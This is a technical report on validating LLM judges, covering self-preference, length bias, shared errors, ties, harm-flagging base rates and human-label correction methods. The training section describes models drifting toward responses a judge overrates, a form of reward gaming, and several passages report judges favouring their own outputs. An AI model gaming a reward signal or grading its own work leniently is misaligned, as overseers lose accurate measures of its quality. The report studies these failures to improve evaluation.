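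High accuracy on single items can also be misleading if the items come from different systems. *IsoVRBench* (2026) shows this for generated video. On several benchmarks of human preferences, a rule based only on which two programs had made the clips predicted 74% to 78% of the preferences, more than VideoReward, a reward model that scores the clips themselves. On one benchmark, the strongest program won 81% of its comparisons and the weakest won 17%, so recognising the programs was enough to predict most preferences. Such a rule would be useless for choosing between two clips by the same program.

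JudgeBench avoids this problem because the same model wrote both responses in each pair, as *FastGuide* (2026) explains. RewardBench 2 avoids it only partly. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good and three bad responses from several models, so a judge could gain some accuracy by recognising the stronger models.

An answer can also be checkable in principle but hard for an LLM judge to check. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) planted errors in proofs written for a computer proof checker. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy ranged from 52% to 78%, depending on the kind of error. A proof checker would settle such cases exactly, so there is little reason to use an LLM judge for them.

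### Preferences that follow the system

Judges may favour their own answers, those of related models, longer answers or a certain style. If the same models always benefit from these preferences, the ranking can be worse than the individual verdicts.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. To separate the two, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the ranks judges gave their own answers to medical questions with the ranks outside judges gave the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text itself.

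Grading by specific criteria doesn't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in tests on health questions and on code. In both, the bias grew with response length. It was also stronger for responses that the judge identified as its own, especially on code.

Other studies found little self-preference or none:

- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters on answers from three model families. The largest family effect was 0.035 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from chance.
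- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge preferred their own family's output 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. A Qwen judge preferred its own 2.8 points less often.
- In *FaithfulBench* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash gave its own advice an average of 0.119, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 0.087. The difference did not change Gemini's rank.
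- *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no leniency towards related models, because each judge agreed least with experts on its own provider's models. This is weak evidence, since leniency would lower agreement too.

Only *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* clearly used human scores to separate bias from quality. The medical study and two of the others compared judges with each other, so they can't show which judge was right. Self-preference probably exists for some judges and tasks, but its size varies too much to assume that a standard correction would work.

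Even a small preference can decide a close ranking. Suppose people prefer a judge's own model in 48% of comparisons, and the judge raises that win rate by 3.8 percentage points. Only about four verdicts in a hundred need to change, which hardly affects the judge's accuracy on single items, but the model now wins almost 52% of the time and overtakes its rival. A judge can also favor models unrelated to it, as GPT-6 Luna did with Anthropic's.

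The evidence on length is also mixed. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses, and found it below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become small, at least for their one set of instructions. But these values are strangely low, since chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that likes long answers could show no correlation if the longer answers were usually worse.

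Nandakishore's figures allow a better check because they separate the pairs in which the shorter response was correct. Qwen3-8B wrongly chose the longer response in 34.2% of those pairs, so it was right in about 66%. Across all pairs, it chose the longer response 55.9% of the time, and the longer response was correct roughly 42% to 47% of the time. It must therefore have been right in about 80% to 86% of the pairs in which the longer response was correct. The difference between the two accuracy rates shows a substantial length bias, though Qwen3-8B is a small model. The reward model in the same test was right in 92% of pairs where the shorter response was correct.

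Style can mislead a judge in the same way. RM-Bench, another benchmark, varies the style of answers while keeping their content fixed. JEV scored 13.5 points lower than GPT-6 on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

Unlike self-preference, a judge's preference for the first or second position isn't tied to any system. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated its verdicts 99% of the time but chose the same position in about 69% of comparisons. If each model appears first equally often, this bias mostly cancels out in the ranking but still makes some individual verdicts wrong. It therefore widens the gap between agreement on rankings and agreement on single items, a gap that self-preference can reverse.

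### Errors that judges share

Asking several judges is a poor way to make single verdicts more reliable when the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two sets of instructions each, were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, with a mean error correlation of 0.21. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 test pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the same formula, these three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

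In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language-model judges from seven model families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items but were right on only 90.9% of them. On a second dataset, the panel reached 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%.

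These are classification tasks, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem when judges graded responses by criteria. On 92 health-benchmark criteria that JEV misjudged, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the three judges' median score never beat the best single judge, though that judge was identified in hindsight.

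Shared errors also make rankings look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared good and bad responses on samples of 100 prompts. On one set of prompts, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each prompt once.

Like LLM judges, the translation metrics at WMT in 2019 shared most of their errors with one another. Adding judges helps little at either level.

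### Coarse scores

LLM judges' coarse scores produce ties on model responses too. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score each response from 1 to 10, and the scores tied on 20.4% of prompts, which counted as errors in their test. This may be one reason the small reward model, whose scores rarely tie, did better than GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2 but not on JudgeBench.

Such ties harm choices between single responses more than they harm averages over many prompts, as at WMT in 2025. They therefore widen the gap between how well the grader agrees with human raters on average and how well it judges single items.

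Unlike METEOR, an LLM judge can give somewhat different scores when it grades the same response several times. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response, GPT-5.4's ties fell by 15.9 points to 4.5%, and its accuracy rose by 9.8 points, from 71.7% to 81.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% with eight scores and a sentence about what to look for. But averaging removes only the random part of a judge's errors. Even if breaking ties explains GPT-5.4's whole gain, more than a third of the broken ties went to a wrong response.

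### Training and selecting models with the judge

Developers also use judges to improve models, either by rewarding responses that score well or by generating several and keeping the best. Both methods can favor responses that the judge overrates, so grading errors that were once harmless can become harmful. Translation has this problem too, as the drop in COMET's reliability at WMT in 2025 suggested.

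Suppose a model writes 16 responses to each prompt and a judge picks the highest-scoring one. Let response quality have a standard deviation of 1, and let the judge's score be quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the scores correlate with quality at 0.71 and have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores on average 1.77 × √2, or 2.50 points, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of this lead. Picking the winner therefore raises quality by an average of 1.25 points, while the judge's scores rise by 2.50.

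Before the selection, the judge's errors averaged zero and would have cancelled out over many prompts. After it, they average +1.25 for this system and zero for any system that did not use the judge. A rival whose responses are 2 points better than the original ones should win, but the judge ranks it second.

A different judge can help only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If its errors have the same spread but correlate with the first judge's at 0.56, it overrates the selected responses by 0.56 × 1.25, or 0.70, and scores them at 1.95, just below the rival's 2. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to use the same family of judges for both the training reward and the final evaluation, and recommends a separate judge, human ratings or an objective check.

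Training a model on a judge's scores carries a similar risk, because the model can learn whatever habits the judge overrates. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' computer tasks, describes about 90% accuracy as a common requirement for judges used in training. The best judge reached 89.7%, so about one in ten of its verdicts was wrong.

### When judges are good enough on single responses

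On many tasks, judges already agree with people well enough to be useful for grading single responses. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, the judge that best matched people agreed with them on 91.1% of 875 verdicts about specific criteria, with a kappa of 0.746. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 agreed with legal experts with a kappa of 0.715, and it passed 66.3% of items, while the experts' majority passed 67.7%.

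Even when a judge agrees with people less often, it may still agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 23 of 32 work samples, or 72%. The study cites 64.7% agreement between people on related comparisons. With only 32 samples, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, so these figures suggest at most that the two rates are similar.

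Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with human raters. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, the scores of two judges correlated at 0.94, and replacing one judge with the other left the ranking of models unchanged. Two judges with the same blind spots could also produce that result.

High overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on the items that most need a judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges were right on 96.5% of items in one task but on only 64.2% of those classed as ambiguous. The ambiguous items accounted for 504 of the 623 errors. Users can rely on such a judge to catch clear failures, but not to settle borderline cases.

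If a judge's confidence shows which cases are difficult, those cases can be sent to another judge. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used GPT-6. On 570 new pairs, this matched GPT-6's accuracy at three-quarters of the cost, although 74% of the pairs still went to GPT-6. The method works less well on elaborately written wrong answers, where JEV was more often confidently wrong.

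Users also need to decide what counts as a single item. The 875 criteria in *L2-Bench* covered 48 tasks, or about 18 criteria each. If the judge is right on 91.1% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all 18 right on only about 19% of tasks (0.911¹⁸). A response's average score over the 18 criteria would still be fairly accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. They don't cancel under a rule that passes a response only if it meets every criterion. *Legal Research Bench* uses such a rule. It therefore chose GPT-5.4 over a Gemini judge with a slightly higher kappa, because GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced between wrongly passing and wrongly failing an item.

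### What carries over from translation

The arithmetic of averaging also applies to LLM judges, because the formula for the correlation between averages contains only the variances and covariances of the scores, whether those scores are for translated sentences or chatbot replies. But METEOR's particular result, a strong correlation for systems and a weak one for sentences, does not carry over. A judge can do well or badly at either level, so users have to measure its performance at the level they need.

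A judge's accuracy on single items can limit its error on averages. If a judge marks answers as right or wrong and makes mistakes on at most 4% of each model's answers, its estimate of each model's share of right answers will be off by at most 4 points. It will therefore correctly order any two models whose true shares differ by more than 8 points on the same test. The 4% limit must hold for each model separately. If ten models each supply a tenth of the answers, a judge with an overall error rate of 4% could misjudge 40% of one model's answers and none of the other models' answers.

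## What should be tested before a judge is used on single responses?

A judge should be tested on the same kind of choice it will make in use. A judge that will choose among answers to one prompt or flag bad outputs therefore needs a different test from one that will rank models. If the judge's scores will serve as rewards in training, its comparisons must also stay accurate as the model being trained changes.

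### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Landesberg measured how much a judge helps in choosing among several answers to the same prompt, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the four, one of them under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the other. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random.

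Landesberg identified the best answer using a reference score between 0 and 1 that came with the data. The study did not rebuild these scores from users' votes, and Landesberg calls them proxies for true quality. The results therefore measure agreement with the proxies, which may differ from agreement with people.

The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the judge captures:

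captured gain = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks)

where each term is an average reference score. Suppose the four answers to a prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score captures nothing. One that ties the first two and rejects the others gets 0.80 on average, or 37% of the possible gain.

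GPT-5's pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Its within-item correlation was only 0.27, and it captured 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The pooled correlation of 0.47 is higher than the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 because some prompts got high scores for all their answers and others got low scores for all of them. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The rest was between answers to the same prompt. Under Robinson's equation, with prompts as the groups, agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement about answers contributes 0.06. If GPT-5 had ranked the answers to each prompt at random, the pooled correlation would still have been about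 0.41. If it had ranked them perfectly, the correlation would have been only about 0.63.

As a judge, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Two or more answers almost always tied for the top score, so the choice between them was usually random.

If judge scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, with correlation r, then choosing the top-scoring answer captures, on average, a share r of the possible gain. An answer that scores one standard deviation above the prompt's average is, on average, r standard deviations better than the average answer. The top score is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the best answer's quality is, so the top-scoring answer's expected lead in quality is r times the best answer's. Landesberg's results for five other judges on 500 of the prompts are close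 to this prediction.

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-item r | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule is only approximate, especially when a judge often ties. In a pilot that drew all four answers from the same model, as developers usually do, GPT-4.1 mini had a within-item correlation of 0.29 but captured only 2.2% of the gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts and its reference scores came from GPT-5.2, so the low figure may be chance, but it is still a reason to measure the captured gain directly.

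The test candidates should also be as similar to one another as the ones the judge will choose between. The data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding it raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

### Asking for a direct comparison

If ties are the problem, a developer could show the judge two answers side by side and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. The direct comparison named a winner in nearly all of these, and 78.5% of its choices were right, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

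The captured gain in this result is inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included the deliberately unhelpful answer, which made them easy to judge. The result also comes from choosing between two answers, which is a different task from choosing among four. When Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs of the four answers, they did worse than with separate scores. GPT-4.1 mini's captured gain fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts, while both used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% in the main test that the two tests probably differed in more than size. Neither format is reliably better, so developers should try both on their own task.

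Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help, because a rescaling that preserves their order leaves every choice the same, apart from any new ties. Across the five judges, such a correction improved the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but lowered the captured gain by only 0.3 percentage points.

Another option is to send doubtful choices to a person. On Landesberg's data, asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score and picking the prompts with the widest intervals worked better than picking those where the top answer had only a small lead. When reference scores could replace the judge's scores on a quarter of the prompts, picking by interval width achieved 26% of the improvement over random selection that a perfect choice of prompts would have brought, while picking by small leads achieved 5%. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the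 time, but their relative widths were still informative.

### Rewarding responses in training

Landesberg did not train any models, but the split between prompts and answers also matters for training. Common training methods compare several responses to the same prompt and make the better-scored ones more likely. A judge that can only tell easy prompts from hard ones gives the model nothing to learn from. The within-item correlation is therefore the right starting point for training too, measured on several responses to each prompt from the model to be trained.

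Testing the judge once before training is not enough, because the model will move towards responses that the judge overrates. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, cite a summarization contest in which developers had tuned their systems to ROUGE, a word-matching metric, until they scored as well as human summarizers. People who read the summaries saw hardly any improvement.

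A developer should collect new human ratings during training, on responses from the current version of the model. If the judge's average score keeps rising while the human average stays flat, the model is learning to produce responses that the judge overrates. A falling within-item correlation between judge and human scores is also a warning, though it can fall because the responses have become more alike.

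### Flagging bad outputs

A judge that flags bad outputs can err by flagging a good output (a false positive) or passing a bad one (a false negative). Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs it passes. How useful the flags are also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%.

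| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, or 16%. If half the answers had been harmful, 90% of the flags would have been right. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of correct flags is

sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because this judge classifies 90% of the answers correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies 98% correctly. Kappa also depends on the base rate. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.80 on a test set that was half harmful, but only 0.24 on these 1,000 answers. Kappa on a balanced test set can therefore be much higher than the judge's kappa in use.

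Whether a 16% hit rate is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads only the 116 flagged answers, instead of all 1,000, finds 18 of the 20 harmful ones. If the chatbot automatically blocks every flagged answer, it also withholds 98 harmless ones.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) found much the same problem in a judge of medical answers. Four models answered clinical questions, many of which lacked information that a doctor would need. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled an answer unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment despite the missing information. Three physicians reviewed 120 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. By majority vote, they found 6.7% unsafe, while the judge had flagged 44%, and they agreed with only about 15% of its flags.

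Afrasyab reports a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. The sensitivity comes from a set of 72 answers, of which the physicians found only seven unsafe. The judge had flagged all seven, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 100%. Afrasyab chose answers that were likely to contain failures, based on the missing information and the instructions the models had received. Choosing them by the judge's labels would have biased the estimate, because failures the judge missed would have been less likely to be included.

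The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Afrasyab tested whether telling models to check for missing evidence made their answers safer. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the measured share of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 percentage points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, which had a specificity of 0.98, it fell by 13.1 points.

One might try to correct such rates for the judge's known errors. If the judge flags a share f of all outputs, the usual estimate of the true share of bad ones is

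(f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

GPT-5.4-nano flagged 24.7% of answers as unsafe under the new instructions. Correcting that figure with a specificity of 0.55 gives an impossible true rate of −37%, because a judge that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers and catches every unsafe one should flag at least 45% of the total. Its specificity must have been higher on the more cautious answers that the new instructions produced. Error rates measured on one mix of outputs can be badly wrong for another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate of a model's score, and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

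Other judges miss too many failures even though their overall agreement is good. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each whole conversation on five aspects of safety. An LLM judge agreed with their consensus at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.77). But when the consensus was "high potential for harm", the judges' sensitivity was only 77.4% to 84.9%, so they missed 15% to 23% of the ratings that matter most for a safety check.

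Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, so a judge that gives graded scores should be tested at several thresholds. The results are commonly summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the judge scores a random bad output as worse than a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judges used to detect incomplete answers from medical chatbots had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review more than 90% of all answers, about as many as if they had chosen answers at random.

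Judges can do much better on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) tested one on 1,285 answers to patients' questions about surgical procedures. The judge correctly classified 94.6% of the correct answers and 90.2% of the incorrect ones. These figures and the reported precision imply that about 28% of the answers were incorrect, so about 86% of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts were right. If the chatbot improved until only 2% of its answers were incorrect, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts would be right.

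### Correcting a judge's averages with human labels

Developers who want to compare two models don't have to choose between human ratings and a judge. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People rate a small random sample of the prompts, the judge scores all of them, and the small sample shows how far off the judge is. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao and colleagues apply this to translation systems. For two systems, their estimate of the true difference in quality is

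λ × J_U + (H_L − λ × J_L)

J_U is the average difference between the two systems' judge scores on the unlabelled prompts. J_L is the same average on the labelled prompts, and H_L is the average difference between the systems' human scores on those same prompts. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge puts model A 6 points ahead of model B on 1,000 unlabelled prompts. On 100 labelled prompts, the judge puts A 5 points ahead, but people put it only 1 point ahead. The judge therefore seems to favour A by 4 points. With λ = 1, the formula subtracts those 4 points, giving an estimate of 6 + (1 − 5) = 2 points.

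Because the labelled prompts are a random sample, J_U and J_L have the same expected value. The two judge terms therefore cancel on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. What a good judge adds is precision. With L labelled and U unlabelled prompts, the best λ is

λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(J)]

where H and J are the human and judge score differences on a single prompt. The variance of the estimate is then

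(Var(H) / L) × [1 − r² × U / (L + U)]

where r is the correlation between H and J. The first factor is the variance with human ratings alone. If there are far more unlabelled than labelled prompts, U / (L + U) is close to 1, and the judge reduces the variance by about r². Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, r² is also the share of human labels that the judge saves.

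| Correlation of score differences | Share of labels saved | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

Weak agreement on single items therefore also limits how much a judge can help compare whole systems. If a judge's score differences on single prompts correlate with human ones at only 0.3, it saves just 9% of the labels, even if it ranked past systems almost perfectly. That record doesn't enter the formula, because the method doesn't assume that the judge's bias will be the same for a new system.

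The formula also works for the average score of one system, with the within-system correlation as r. METEOR had a correlation of 0.331 on Chinese–English sentences, so it would have saved about 11% of the human ratings, despite its correlation of 0.964 on whole systems. Chaganty and colleagues found similar savings in practice. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and found that BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and similar metrics could have saved only 7% to 13% of them. ROUGE ranked the question-answering systems well, but its correlation with human verdicts on one system's answers was 0.31.

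Noise in the human ratings lowers the saving too. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with the score that many raters would give on average, and let γ be the variance of single ratings around that score, divided by the variance of the score itself. Chaganty and colleagues' formula for efficiency then implies a saving of

ρ² / (1 + γ)

For most of their rating tasks, γ was close to 1, so even a perfect metric would have saved only about half the ratings. When they asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, and counted the edits, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. Better instructions for human raters can therefore make an unchanged judge more useful.

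Experiments on current systems support the method. Gao and colleagues drew random samples from six WMT tests and computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, the LLM-based metric, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than those based only on human ratings. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applied a similar method to comparisons between language models, and the predicted saving in human annotation matched the actual saving almost perfectly.

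Both systems should answer the same prompts, because using separate prompts increased the variance in nearly all of Gao and colleagues' comparisons. With few human labels, the standard significance test can give too many false positives. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the score differences to show how large a difference chance alone could produce.

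The correction applies only to averages. It can show that a judge overrates model A by 4 points, but not which of A's responses the judge overrated.

### When the judge is no better than the model

A judge is least helpful for evaluating a new model that may be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that uncorrected scores can then exactly reverse the ranking of models. Suppose the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and each new model gets right everything that the judge gets right and more. The judge marks the additional correct answers as mistakes, so the model with the most of them gets the lowest score. Real models don't improve so neatly, but the ranking of the ten best models also changed a great deal when the answer key came from Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions on the knowledge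 test MMLU correctly.

Human labels can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of labels needed. Their result applies when each verdict is either "right" or "wrong" and the judge is correct at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then at most 0.5, so no unbiased method of combining a random sample of labels with the verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

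Agreement alone doesn't show how many labels a judge can save. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of them mistakenly. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.67, which saves 44% of the labels. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels.

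In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts could replace fewer than half of the ground-truth labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat.

The limit is looser if judging is easier than answering, as it can be when the judge sees a correct reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical maximum saving rises to three quarters. Developers can estimate their own saving by rating a small sample and computing the correlation between their ratings and the judge's.

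### A protocol for each use

The table lists the minimum a validation should report for each use. The last row is for developers who can collect some human ratings every time they compare models.

| Use | Grouping and statistic | Human ratings | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | System-level tau or pairwise accuracy, with and without outliers, and among the closest models | One rating per response on many prompts, with a second group of raters on part of them | Resample prompts, and repeat the analysis with each model left out |
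| Choosing among answers to one prompt | Within-item correlation, share of ties and captured gain, on candidates from the model in use | At least two raters for every candidate, and the second rater's captured gain for comparison | Resample whole prompts with all their candidates |
| Flagging bad outputs | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the share of correct flags at the expected base rate | Two or three raters for flagged outputs and for a random sample of passed ones | Base the interval for sensitivity on the number of bad outputs |
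| Rewarding responses in training | Within-item correlation on the current model's responses, and human scores before and after training | As for choosing among answers, repeated during training | Resample whole prompts at each stage |
| Comparing models with some human labels | Corrected difference between models, and correlation of score differences on the same prompts | One rating per response on a random sample of prompts | Interval for the corrected difference, with a permutation test if labels are few |

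Repeat ratings help single scores more than averages, so the advice on them differs between the two uses. Suppose real quality and rating noise have equal variance and a developer can pay for 1,000 ratings. Rating 1,000 responses once each gives an average with a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations of quality. Rating 500 responses twice each increases that error to 0.055. For single responses, the second rating raises the reliability of each human score from 0.50 to 0.67 and lets the developer see how often people disagree.

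A test of a judge used for flagging needs enough bad outputs, which can be rare. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 points takes roughly 35 of them. At a base rate of 2%, people would have to read about 1,750 random outputs to find that many, so it makes sense to add outputs that are likely to be bad according to evidence other than the judge's verdicts. People also need to check outputs the judge passed. In the example with 1,000 chatbot answers, a reviewer who read 300 of the 884 passed answers and found nothing harmful could conclude only that fewer than about 1% of the passed answers were harmful. The judge could therefore have missed up to nine harmful answers while catching 18, which would make its sensitivity as low as 67%.

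Whatever the use, developers should choose the judge, its instructions and any threshold on one set of human ratings and report results on another. If they use the same ratings for both, the results will partly reflect how well they fitted the judge to those ratings. They should test again whenever they change the judge or its instructions, and when the outputs being graded change substantially, as they did when Afrasyab's models received more cautious instructions.
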